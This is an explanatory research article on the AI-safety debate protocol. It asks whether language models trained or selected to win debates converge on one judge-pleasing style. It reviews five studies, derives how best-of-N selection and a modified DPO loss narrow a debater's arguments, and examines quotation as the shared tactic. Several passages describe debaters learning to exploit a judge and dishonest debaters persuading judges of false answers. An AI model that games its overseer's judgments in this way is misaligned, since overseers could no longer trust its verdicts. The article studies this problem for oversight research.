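# Do language models trained to win debates converge on the same judge-pleasing style?

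## The debate experiments and what convergence would mean

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising an AI system that knows more, or can do more, than the people who check its work. Two copies of a language model argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. If each copy exposes the other's errors, the judge can reach a correct verdict on a question that would otherwise be too hard. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the search for supervision methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable.

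In 2023 and 2024, several research groups tested debate with language models. Some sampled many arguments from a model and kept the most persuasive, and two trained models to win. Both methods favour whatever works on the judge. If the same few habits (heavy quotation, long speeches, confident wording) work on every question, debaters could settle into one judge-pleasing style. They could then lose the ability to find the specific objection that defeats a particular false claim, which the case for debate relies on them to do.

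### The 2018 proposal and its need for refutations

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

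"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can follow the point once Alice raises it. The exchange also stays short, because the agents follow one path through a very large tree of possible arguments and don't discuss other points, such as the beaches and the weather.

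The proposal rests on a central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, Irving and colleagues hoped, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A debate of two moves shows what the claim demands of the opponent. Let H(q, x, y) equal 1 if the judge sides with Alice after she makes statement x about question q and Bob replies with y. Alice can guarantee a win exactly when

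∃x ∀y : H(q, x, y) = 1

or, in words, when some statement of hers survives every reply. A false statement fails this test if even one reply exposes it. But a real opponent does not try every reply. A trained Bob produces replies from some limited set, R(x), and against him Alice needs only a statement that survives the replies in R(x). A lie then succeeds whenever its refutation lies outside that set.

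Longer debates add more alternating moves. Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks a single agent's answers can settle only problems in the smaller class NP. Because the proof assumes optimal play, it doesn't guarantee a correct result when an opponent misses the decisive reply.

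A debater does not need to make many objections in one debate, because under optimal play the debate follows a single line of argument and one exposed flaw is enough to win. A debater who always found the decisive objection could repeat it every time the same question came up without doing harm. Variety matters because the decisive objection differs from one false claim to the next, and because in practice a debater cannot be sure which objection is decisive.

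Irving and colleagues foresaw several ways the opponent could fall short. A stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute, which is one reason for self-play, where both sides share the same weights. Training might also cycle, with both agents becoming honest and forgetting how to point out lies, until one returns to lying and wins for a while. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) noted another difficulty, that the original framework assumed the honest side could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that can use exponentially many.

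*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) examined debates between people in which the judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. Debaters can also lose after finding the right refutation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) examined 12 debates on a synthetic logic task that ended in a wrong verdict. Eleven of the verdicts came from the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly.

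### The hidden-story task

Language models in 2018 could not sustain a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues ran their first test on images of handwritten digits. The agents saw the whole image, and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. With six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest agent each committed to an answer and then took turns choosing the six pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The agents' extra information stood in for better reasoning than the judge's, which is much harder to arrange.

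Michael and colleagues used the same device with text. Their debaters read a short story that the judge had not read. The questions came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset built from passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). People who had read the whole passage wrote and checked the questions. Annotators under tight time limits could answer only half of them, so skimming was unreliable.

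QuALITY offers four answers per question, but the debate experiments keep only the correct one and a "distractor", the wrong answer that annotators found most tempting. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also kept only questions that every annotator working without time pressure had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous, and that fewer than half of those working under time pressure had got right. They used only science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which their human judges were unlikely to have read. Michael and colleagues had used the same kind of story, which gave their judges little initial basis for choosing an answer. In 91% of cases, those judges began with a credence between 45% and 55% in either answer.

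A judge in this position cannot catch an invented plot, so the experimenters supplied a tool for verifying quotes. In the version Khan and colleagues used, a debater places tags around any passage it quotes. A program then looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks the passage as verified or unverified. The experimenters instruct the judge to trust only verified quotes. A verified mark shows only that the words occur in the story, not that they support the debater's conclusion. With several thousand words to choose from, a debater can often find a genuine passage that seems to favour the wrong answer.

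Verified quotes are the only facts in the debate that the judge can take as certain, so any skilled debater has good reason to use them. Khan and colleagues also prompted their debaters to support their points with quotes, bring in new ones each round, and point out when an opponent had none. Some of the similarity between debaters therefore existed before any selection took place.

The experiments also differ from the 2018 game in who chooses the answers. Irving and colleagues let both agents choose their own, so neither had to lie. In the hidden-story task, the experimenters assign the answers, and one debater must always defend a false one. This lets the experimenters check the judge's decisions against the known truth. It also means that a model in self-play practises arguing for wrong answers as often as right ones.

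To find out what the opponent contributes, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison. A single consultant argues for an assigned answer, correct half the time, and the judge may ask questions. They intended it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and highly rated outputs become more likely. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful.

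### Win rate, Elo and judge accuracy

Khan and colleagues define a debater's win rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks that debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the two debaters swap sides and the experimenters average the results. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers.

With many debaters, a table of pairwise win rates becomes hard to read, and researchers summarise it with Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. Khan and colleagues fit a rating E to each debater so that the expected win rate of debater 1 against debater 2 is

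1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

With a constant of 400 in the rating formula, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of debates. Kenton and colleagues use 500, so the same lead corresponds to winning 61%, and the ratings in the two studies are not on a common scale.

Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer. To measure it, experimenters have a model debate a copy of itself, so that neither side is more skilled. A model that became equally better at defending right and wrong answers would have a higher win rate against its older versions without making the judge more accurate. Accuracy improves with skill only if the skill helps the correct side more. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of arguing for the correct answer did grow as debaters became more persuasive.

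Win rate, Elo rating and effect on the judge's accuracy don't measure how varied a debater's speeches are. A debater that reuses one all-purpose speech could score the same on all three as one that tailors its speech to each debate.

### The studies of 2023 and 2024

Five studies supply most of the evidence from these years. Michael and colleagues worked mainly with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, and added GPT-4 for comparison. Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N arguments, a second model without access to the story rates how persuasive each one is, and the top-rated argument goes into the debate. Kenton and colleagues applied a similar method to nine tasks, most of them with no hidden text. The other two studies trained their debaters. One was an Anthropic experiment that Ansh Radhakrishnan described in 2023, and the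 other was *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024).

| Study | Debaters | Optimisation | Judge | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People; GPT-4 | None | People | Accuracy of 84% in human debate, 74% in human consultancy; with GPT-4, 78% and 80% |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts; best-of-N | A model, also in training | Elo rose with training; stronger debaters brought no clear gain in accuracy |
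| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo and other models | Best-of-N and revision after criticism | Models; people | Accuracy of 76% with model judges and 88% with human judges; 48% and 60% without debate |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best-of-4 | Models, mostly weaker | Debate beat consultancy; clear gain over an unaided judge only with a hidden text |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Imitation of earlier debates, then preference training in self-play | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | Win rate rose from 31% to 67%; accuracy rose by 4 percentage points |

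Only Radhakrishnan, and Arnesen and colleagues, changed the debaters' weights by rewarding wins. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned one model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to imitate arguments from human debates, without using judges' verdicts. Best-of-N is a stand-in for training that doesn't change the weights, and Kenton and colleagues cautioned that their results gave no direct evidence about debate as a training method. In their experiments, choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's Elo rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy.

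Evidence about debaters strictly trained to win comes from two projects with different designs. In Radhakrishnan's experiment, each side wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, so the model could anticipate objections but never had to answer one. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during the project, but those figures come from successive versions of a judge that was itself learning from the correct answers.

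Arnesen and colleagues gave each debater two speeches, the second written after reading the opponent's first, and kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained. The win rates of 31% and 67% are against an average opponent drawn from checkpoints of the same training run, so they measure improvement over the model's earlier versions, not performance against a different model. In direct contests, the final version beat the starting one 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy rose by 4 points, a small but statistically significant gain, even though the debaters were not rewarded for making the judge accurate.

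Later work has relied more on training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier experiments, that reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge has raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a strong model on the verdicts of a weak judge with frozen weights. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether a weak judge produces better reward labels with debate than with consultancy or with the answer alone. These experiments can test explanations for what the earlier debaters learned, but they use different models and tasks, so they cannot directly establish what those debaters learned.

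### Three meanings of convergence

Debaters could "converge" in three senses. Their average use of some tactic could rise, for example if speeches came to contain more quoted words. Samples from one model could become more alike, so that ten speeches on the same question share their structure and phrasing. Or debaters could use fewer distinct lines of attack per question, where a line of attack is a separate reason for rejecting a claim, not a rewording of the same reason. Only this last change bears directly on the 2018 argument, because it reduces the number of different replies a false claim has to withstand.

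A tactic can spread while the lines of attack remain, as an invented example shows. Suppose a captain in a hidden story turns a spaceship around halfway to Mars. The correct explanation is a fuel leak, but the opponent claims the captain feared a mutiny. The story contains three good reasons to reject that claim: the captain gave the order before the crew began to complain, the crew had voted to support the captain, and the captain wrote about the leak at length in a private log without mentioning the crew.

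Suppose that, of ten speeches sampled before training, four rely on the order of events, three on the vote and three on the log. Four of the ten include a verified quote. After training, all ten include one, but the model still uses the same three lines of argument in the same proportions.

In a different outcome, all ten speeches after training quote the log. The rate of quotation is again 100%, so a researcher who counted only quotes would see no difference. But the model now has only one argument. It has lost the habit of pointing to the order of events, which would have settled the matter even if the opponent produced a passage in which the captain admits to falsifying the log.

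Similarity of wording is just as uncertain a guide. Ten speeches could make the point about the order of events in ten different ways, and a measure of shared words would show variety even though all ten gave the same reason. Speeches can also share wording while raising different objections. In a transcript that Arnesen and colleagues published, two copies of their fully trained model dispute whether a family is travelling through space as missionaries or to make money. Each copy opens its second speech by saying that the opponent's argument rests on a misinterpretation of a character's words, in sentences that are identical apart from the names. One copy then objects that the grandfather's remark about money is a personal grievance, and the other that a remark about having babies concerns reproduction and not colonisation. This is only one transcript, and the shared phrase may have been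 there before training.

A fall in the number of lines of attack can also be harmless. If the crew's vote had taken place on another ship, a model that stopped mentioning it would have dropped a mistaken objection. A useful count has to separate sound objections from unsound ones, so someone has to read the story.

The kind of optimisation also affects what can converge. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, so it can make the selected arguments more alike but not the model's own samples. Training on wins can change the samples too. Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues both published counts of quotation and repetition, and Khan and colleagues also counted words per argument. These figures mainly describe the average use of tactics. None of the five studies reports the number of distinct lines of attack per question, so we can only draw conclusions about them from transcripts or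 from indirect tests, such as removing the debaters' chance to reply and seeing whether the judge does worse.

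## How training against a judge concentrates arguments

Rewarding a debater for winning makes the arguments the judge prefers more common and the others rarer, by an amount that depends on the training procedure. Best-of-N uses only a rater's ranking of the arguments, so a tiny preference counts as much as a large one. The loss Arnesen and colleagues used responds to the size of the judge's preference, and it also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. With a few assumptions, we can calculate how far each method would narrow a debater's choice of arguments.

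### Best-of-N selection

To choose each speech, Khan and colleagues had the debater model write N responses to the same prompt, each with a private planning section and an argument. A program removed the planning and checked the quotes. It then placed each argument in the transcript opposite a dummy reply, "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong", because the debaters wrote at the same time and the opponent's real speech wasn't available. A preference model, usually GPT-4-Turbo, read the result and predicted a single token, A or B, for the winning answer. The argument that gave the debater's own letter the highest log probability entered the debate.

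Khan and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, to get a varied set of arguments to choose from. They used 0.4 for a single response, 0.8 for up to 16 responses and 1.0 for 32. Debaters stopped gaining skill beyond 16 responses, and Khan and colleagues suspected that the higher temperature had made the arguments too diverse.

One of their examples comes from a debate about how a story's narrator, Corrigan, regards Gorb, a man posing as an alien. The preference model gave the debater's answer a probability of 99.98% after reading one candidate argument and 95.35% after reading another. Best-of-N always keeps the higher-scoring argument, even though both scores here are close to certainty. Both arguments make the same point, that Corrigan's distrust of Gorb rules out admiration, and they differ mainly in the passages they quote.

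The scores varied more when the debater defended the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues took this to mean that there are many unpersuasive ways to argue for a wrong answer, and that best-of-N discards them. If so, selection changes the dishonest side's speeches more than the honest side's.

The winning argument also depends on which model rates the speeches. When GPT-4-Base chose the speeches and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, judge accuracy was lower than when GPT-4-Turbo did both. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the two models' different preferences. Best-of-N may therefore select a style that one model prefers and another does not.

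Some of the debaters also revised their arguments. A critic model that could read the story wrote several critiques, a preference model picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote its speech. The critic looked for the same faults on every question, such as repeated quotes, unverified quotes and evidence that helped the other side. Revising this way can make speeches more alike even when the critic's advice is good.

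### Reinforcement learning on the judge's logits

In Radhakrishnan's experiment, a single model wrote the arguments for both answers, A and B. The rewards came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. If ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the logits for the tokens "A" and "B", the rewards for the two arguments are

r_A = ℓ_A − ℓ_B

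r_B = ℓ_B − ℓ_A

so one argument gains exactly what the other loses. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes the better-rewarded arguments more likely. Radhakrishnan at first added a separate score from a preference model, but later runs gave similar results without it.

The difference between the logits has a simple meaning. If p is the judge's probability for A when A and B are the only options, then

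ℓ_A − ℓ_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is the logarithm of the odds. The reward is 0.85 at a probability of 70%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. Moving the judge from 90% to 99% therefore earns about five times as much as moving it from 70% to 79%. This reward has no upper limit, and it strongly favours arguments that leave the judge almost certain.

The arguments being compared also defend different answers, so the reward depends partly on how easy the assigned answer is to defend. A good argument for a hopeless answer earns a negative reward, while a careless argument for an obvious answer may earn a positive one. The algorithm can separate the quality of an argument from the ease of the assignment only by estimating how well each side usually does, or by averaging over many debates.

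Radhakrishnan's published pseudocode shows no explicit penalty for drifting away from the starting model, although the PPO routine it calls may have included one. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that without such a penalty, the diversity of a model's outputs keeps falling during training, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers accuracy on the training problems.

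Radhakrishnan's judge was also learning for part of the experiment, so a trick that fooled it early on might have stopped working later, whereas a fixed judge would remain vulnerable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that rewards from a fixed judge are easier to exploit than rewards based on reference answers or the rules of a game.

### Branching rollouts and the modified DPO loss

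Arnesen and colleagues compared speeches that defend the same answer. For each debate, they picked one side as the target. In the first turn, the target model wrote two alternative speeches and its opponent wrote one, which gave two versions of the debate. In the second turn, the target wrote two alternatives within each version, which gave four complete transcripts. The judge reported its confidence in the target's answer for each transcript.

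A second-turn speech appears in only one transcript, so its score is the judge's confidence in that transcript. A first-turn speech appears in two, and its score is their average. Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.70 and 0.60 in the two transcripts that begin with one first-turn speech, and 0.55 and 0.45 in the two that begin with the other. The first-turn speeches then score 0.65 and 0.50. A first-turn speech's score therefore depends partly on the rest of the debate, including the opponent's reply.

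Each branching debate yields three pairs of speeches, one from the first turn and two from the second. Each side is the target once for each of the 1,252 questions, which gives 7,512 pairs. Arnesen and colleagues collected one such set from the supervised model and another from the model trained on that set, then trained the final debater on both sets.

Standard DPO records only which speech in a pair is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. Leaving aside a small imitation term, their loss for a pair of speeches is

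L = H(P, P_θ)

P = σ(γC(y₀) − γC(y₁))

P_θ = σ(β[log(π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x))])

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the prompt, which contains the story, the question, the assigned answer and any earlier speeches.
- y₀ and y₁ are the two speeches.
- C(y) is the judge's confidence in the debater's answer after speech y, estimated from the branches.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes speech y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, here the supervised model from which training starts.
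- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability.
- γ sets how strongly a difference in confidence counts as a preference.
- β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model.
- P is the target probability that y₀ is the better speech, and P_θ is the probability implied by the model's current weights.
- H is cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch that is lowest when P_θ equals P.

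Arnesen and colleagues set γ to 7 and β to 0.5. The target for the opening speeches above is σ(7 × 0.15), or about 74%. The imitation term, with a weight of 0.005, trains the model to write the higher-scoring speech more often.

Standard DPO corresponds to an infinite γ, so its target is 100% for the better speech even if the judge's confidence differs by only a thousandth. If the judge's rankings are consistent, that loss has no finite optimum, because the model can always reduce it by making the worse speech less likely. Models trained on the logarithm of the judge's confidence or on its log-odds beat the standard version in 67% and 71% of debates, respectively, and lost narrowly to the model trained on the confidence itself. The graded targets therefore produced stronger debaters, and they also put less pressure on a model to drop a slightly weaker argument.

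### The optimum of the loss

An idealised model with enough data could match every target exactly, so that P_θ = P for every pair of speeches. Because σ never gives the same output for two different inputs, the inputs must then be equal:

β[log(π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x))] = γ[C(y₀) − C(y₁)]

Dividing by β and moving the terms for each speech to its own side shows that log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − (γ/β)C(y) has the same value for every speech. Calling that value −log Z(x) and rearranging gives

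π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((γ/β)C(y)) / Z(x)

where π* is the optimal model and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp((γ/β)C(y)) over all speeches, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With γ = 7 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 14C.

This has the same form as the solution for ordinary DPO, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives for a general reward r, with exponent r/β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same form for reinforcement learning that maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution has moved from the reference. Both methods reweight the starting distribution towards outputs with higher rewards.

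The invented story about the spaceship captain shows how strong the tilt is. The opponent claims the captain turned back for fear of a mutiny. Suppose the debater now has four lines of attack: the captain's private log, the order of events, the crew's vote and an engineer's remark that the tanks are almost dry. The supervised model uses each a quarter of the time. The judge's confidence is 0.70 after a speech about the log, 0.65 after one about the order of events, 0.60 for the vote and 0.55 for the tanks.

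Each step of 0.05 in confidence multiplies a line's weight by e^0.7, or about 2. If the tanks have a weight of 1, the log has 8.17, the order of events 4.06 and the vote 2.01. Dividing each weight by the total of 15.24 gives shares of about 54% for the log, 27% for the order of events, 13% for the vote and 7% for the tanks.

Such distributions can be compared by their effective number of lines, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of line i. It equals 4 when four lines are equally common and 1 when only one remains. Here it falls from 4 to about 3.1. The judge's favourite line becomes twice as common, but the debater still uses all four. About one speech in fifteen mentions the tanks.

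This result depends on how much the judge's confidence differs between lines of attack. If it were 0.90 after the log and 0.49 after each of the others, the debater would use the log in 99% of its speeches. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps every option above zero probability when the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a large enough gap between the best and second-best rewards, relative to β, can still push almost all the probability onto one strategy. The two results are compatible because a line of attack that appears once in ten thousand speeches has a probability above zero but is of little use in a real debate.

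Arnesen and colleagues also limited the tilt by starting each round of DPO from the supervised model. If they had instead started the second round from the first round's result, and used that result as the new reference, the exponents could have added up to 28C. The log's share in the original example would then have reached 76%.

They used γ = 10 for consultancy, so their consultants had a stronger tilt from the start. The exponent is then 20C, and the same four confidences would give the log 64% of the speeches. This setting, rather than the presence of an opponent, could therefore explain part of any difference in variety between their debaters and consultants.

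The same formula applies to tactics. In the earlier version of the captain example, four speeches in ten contained a verified quote. If a quote adds 0.05 to the judge's confidence, the odds of including one double, and the share of speeches with a quote rises from 40% to 57%. If it adds 0.10, the share reaches 73%. If quotes start out equally common in every line of argument and help each line equally, rewarding them has no effect on the final mix of lines.

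The derivation treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so a habit learned on one story can carry over to another, where it may not help. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found signs of this in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Trained models gave fewer distinct answers even on questions they had not yet solved, and with equal numbers of samples they eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the base model did. This loss should not have occurred if training on each question had no effect on the others. For debaters, habits that work on many stories, such as quoting, seem more likely to carry over than an objection about one captain's log.

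### Best-of-16 on the same four lines

Best-of-N produces a much sharper change. Suppose that the preference model ranks every speech about the log above every speech about the order of events, and so on down to the tanks. Best-of-16 then fails to pick the log only if none of the 16 samples mentions it. Each sample misses it with probability 0.75, so the log wins with probability

1 − 0.75^16 ≈ 0.99

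The size of the judge's preference doesn't affect the result, which would be the same if the four confidences were 0.601, 0.600, 0.599 and 0.598. With those confidences, by contrast, the optimum of the DPO loss would leave all four lines at almost exactly 25%. The number of samples does affect the result. Kenton and colleagues chose the best of four, which would select the log 68% of the time under the same strict ranking.

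Real ratings are unlikely to be so strict, because speeches that use the same line vary in quality. Suppose that one speech in ten is outstanding, whatever its line, and that the preference model ranks every outstanding speech above every ordinary one. Within each group, it still ranks the lines in the same order. Each sample then has a 2.5% chance of being an outstanding speech about the log, and the log wins if at least one of the 16 samples is such a speech, which happens only 33% of the time. The log also usually wins when none of the samples is outstanding, which brings its total share to about 52%.

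| Line of attack | Judge's confidence | Before optimisation | Optimum of the DPO loss | Best-of-16, strict ranking | Best-of-16, one speech in ten outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain's log | 0.70 | 25% | 54% | 99% | 52% |
| Order of events | 0.65 | 25% | 27% | 1% | 23% |
| Crew's vote | 0.60 | 25% | 13% | under 0.01% | 15% |
| Empty tanks | 0.55 | 25% | 7% | under 0.01% | 10% |
| Effective number of lines | | 4 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

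Random errors in the ratings have a similar effect, because training rewards a higher score whether it comes from an error or a better speech. Such errors are common enough to matter. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, while remaining more than 98% confident.

Errors also weaken the tilt in DPO. The true gap between the log and the tanks is 0.15, which should make the log about eight times as common as the tanks. Suppose the measured gap is 0.45 in half of the comparisons and −0.15 in the other half. The targets are then 96% and 26%, which average 61% instead of the correct 74%. If the model matches that average, the log becomes only about 2.4 times as common.

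The effect of uneven quality is harder to predict under DPO. Because the weights grow exponentially, a line of attack gains from a few excellent speeches even if its average is low. Suppose that half of the speeches about the tanks earn a confidence of 0.75 and the other half 0.35. The average is still 0.55, but the line's share rises from 7% to 37%, slightly more than the log's. The debater would still argue about the tanks, but almost always in the stronger ways. If the log were the uneven line instead, its share would rise to about 90%.

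These effects weaken a preference only when the judge's errors are random. If the judge always overrates speeches about the log, the error is part of C, and optimisation amplifies it like any other preference. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites theoretical work showing that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that varied panels of judges may reduce the risk.

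Best-of-N doesn't change the model's weights, so without selection, each of the four lines of argument will still appear in 25% of new samples. The discarded speeches also remain available, so an experimenter could choose one speech from each line instead of the top-scoring speech overall. If best-of-N were applied after DPO, it would select from a set that DPO had already narrowed.

### Prompts and imitation data

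The prompts standardised tone and structure as well as the use of quotes. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same prompt apart from the assigned answer, partly so that differences in wording would not reveal to the judge which side was correct. The prompt specified a "scholarly yet assertive tone", listed what the judge would reward, and set out a plan for each speech: give context and an opening case in round one, find the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument in round two, and answer the opponent's criticisms in round three. Two debaters that follow this plan will sound alike even if neither has been trained with rewards. But the prompt also encouraged variety by stating that new arguments would earn points and repeated ones would lose them.

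The judge still influenced the prompts, however, because Khan and colleagues tested different versions in tournaments and kept the features that raised the debaters' Elo ratings. The planning section, for example, raised them by a large amount. This process also selected for winning, but through people revising the prompts rather than an algorithm updating the model's weights.

Arnesen and colleagues based their prompts on Khan's. They told the debater that every statement it makes "is supported by evidence and logical reasoning", and instructed it to criticise the opponent and build up its own case. During training they used several prompts with the same meaning to keep the model from depending on one exact wording, but they asked for the same kind of speech in every version.

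The imitation data had a more direct effect on the weights. Before DPO began, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 2,574 debate speeches. People wrote 564 of them, in 97 of the debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. The other 2,010, or 78%, came from 335 debates by one configuration in Khan's experiments, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 selection. Arnesen's team chose it because it was the best-performing debater.

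Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce texts like its training examples. A model fine-tuned only on the speeches that Khan and colleagues selected, with the rejected ones left out of the training data, can therefore keep favoring the selected kind of speech even after the selection stops.

An extreme version of the captain example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose best-of-32 selects the log almost every time, while the human speeches divide evenly among the four lines. A model that imitates this mixture uses the log in about 84% of its speeches, or 1.9 effective lines. If DPO then applies the tilt of 14C, the log's share rises to 95% and the effective number falls to 1.3. Most of the loss would have happened in the drop from 4 lines to 1.9, before the debater received any reward for winning.

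Training on a judge's preferences narrows a model's range of arguments if the model already favours what the judge likes, but it can broaden that range if the judge dislikes the model's habits. For example, if the judge's confidence were 0.55 for the log and 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 for the other lines, the same DPO loss would reduce the log's share from 84% to 52% and raise the effective number of lines from 1.9 to 3.2.

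Measurements on other tasks support examining each training stage separately. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two model lines, Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. Think lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct during DPO. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased Think's diversity. These models were not debaters, and the data at each stage differed from Arnesen's, so the results can't show which stage mattered more for debate, but they do show that preference training need not be the main cause of lost diversity.

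Arnesen's group had already seen the same problem in preliminary work with other models. Before fine-tuning, their debaters tended to produce vague speeches with openings such as "Good morning, judge". Imitating about a hundred human debates made the models briefer, more combative and better at using evidence. Models that also imitated GPT-4-Turbo had a more neutral tone than those that imitated only people. The researchers attributed this difference to the training data, not the debate objective.

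The results of a before-and-after comparison therefore depend on which model is the starting point. Comparing the original Llama 3 with the final debater would attribute habits copied from GPT-4-Turbo to the reward. Arnesen and colleagues compared the supervised model with later checkpoints, which removes the effect of the imitation data but starts from a model that may already have lost much of its variety. If both the supervised model and the later checkpoints produce few distinct arguments, the reward may have had no effect, or there may have been little variety left for it to remove.

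Even that comparison doesn't fully isolate the judge's preferences, because further training can change a model regardless of the labels. A useful control would repeat the DPO training with the judge's confidences shuffled among the speeches and compare the results. The judge's own training is another complication, because Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on human verdicts about transcripts from the same two collections that supplied the debaters' examples. They suspected that the judge may have distrusted their early consultants partly because the consultants' speeches differed from those it was trained on. If the same was true in debate, part of what the debaters learned from the reward was to sound more like the speeches they had already imitated.

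## Quoting as the tactic that winning debaters share

Quotation has the clearest link with winning of any habit researchers have counted in debaters' speeches. Arnesen and colleagues found that their fully trained debater quoted 96% more words than the supervised model it started from. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more verified quotes, chose longer ones and invented fewer. This is convergence in the narrowest sense, a rise in the average use of one tactic. Whether it helps debaters refute false claims depends on which passages they quote and what they leave out to make room.

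### Counts from two experiments

The supervised model had already learned to quote by imitating debates. Preference training then almost doubled the number of quoted words. The prompt can't explain the change, since the model received the same instructions before and after. In their published prompts, Arnesen and colleagues ask debaters for evidence but never mention quotes. They do ask consultants for quotes, yet the consultants quoted less as training went on.

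The 96% figure covers every quoted word, whatever the quote is used for. A debater can raise it by quoting new passages, quoting more of the same passages, or repeating a quote in its second speech. The speeches also have a length limit, so extra quotation replaces other text.

Khan and colleagues counted the quotes that some of their tournament's 20 debaters used in self-play debates on 400 questions. They sorted the quotes into verified, unverified, and those in ordinary quotation marks without the required tags. They also counted a quote as invented if it was longer than seven words and shared no sequence of words with the story. Weaker debaters invented more quotes and repeated themselves more often. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model, used mostly verified quotes, which Khan and colleagues think is one reason for its success.

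A more capable model may be better at both copying text and arguing, which makes comparisons between models hard to interpret. Comparing versions of the same model is more useful. For every base model, the versions with best-of-N selection or revision after criticism used more verified quotes on average than the plain version. With revision, part of the increase came from the critic's prompt, which included instructions to suggest better quotes and point out unverified ones. Best-of-N selection gave the debater no such advice and only kept the speech that the preference model scored as most persuasive, so the increase with best-of-N reflects that model's scoring.

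The number of quotes alone doesn't decide debates. Claude models used more quotes than the GPT models, but their quotes were shorter, and GPT-4-Turbo had higher ratings. Longer speeches probably don't explain the differences either, because Khan and colleagues asked for arguments of about 100 words and rejected or shortened those over 150.

### A training run in which quotation stayed level

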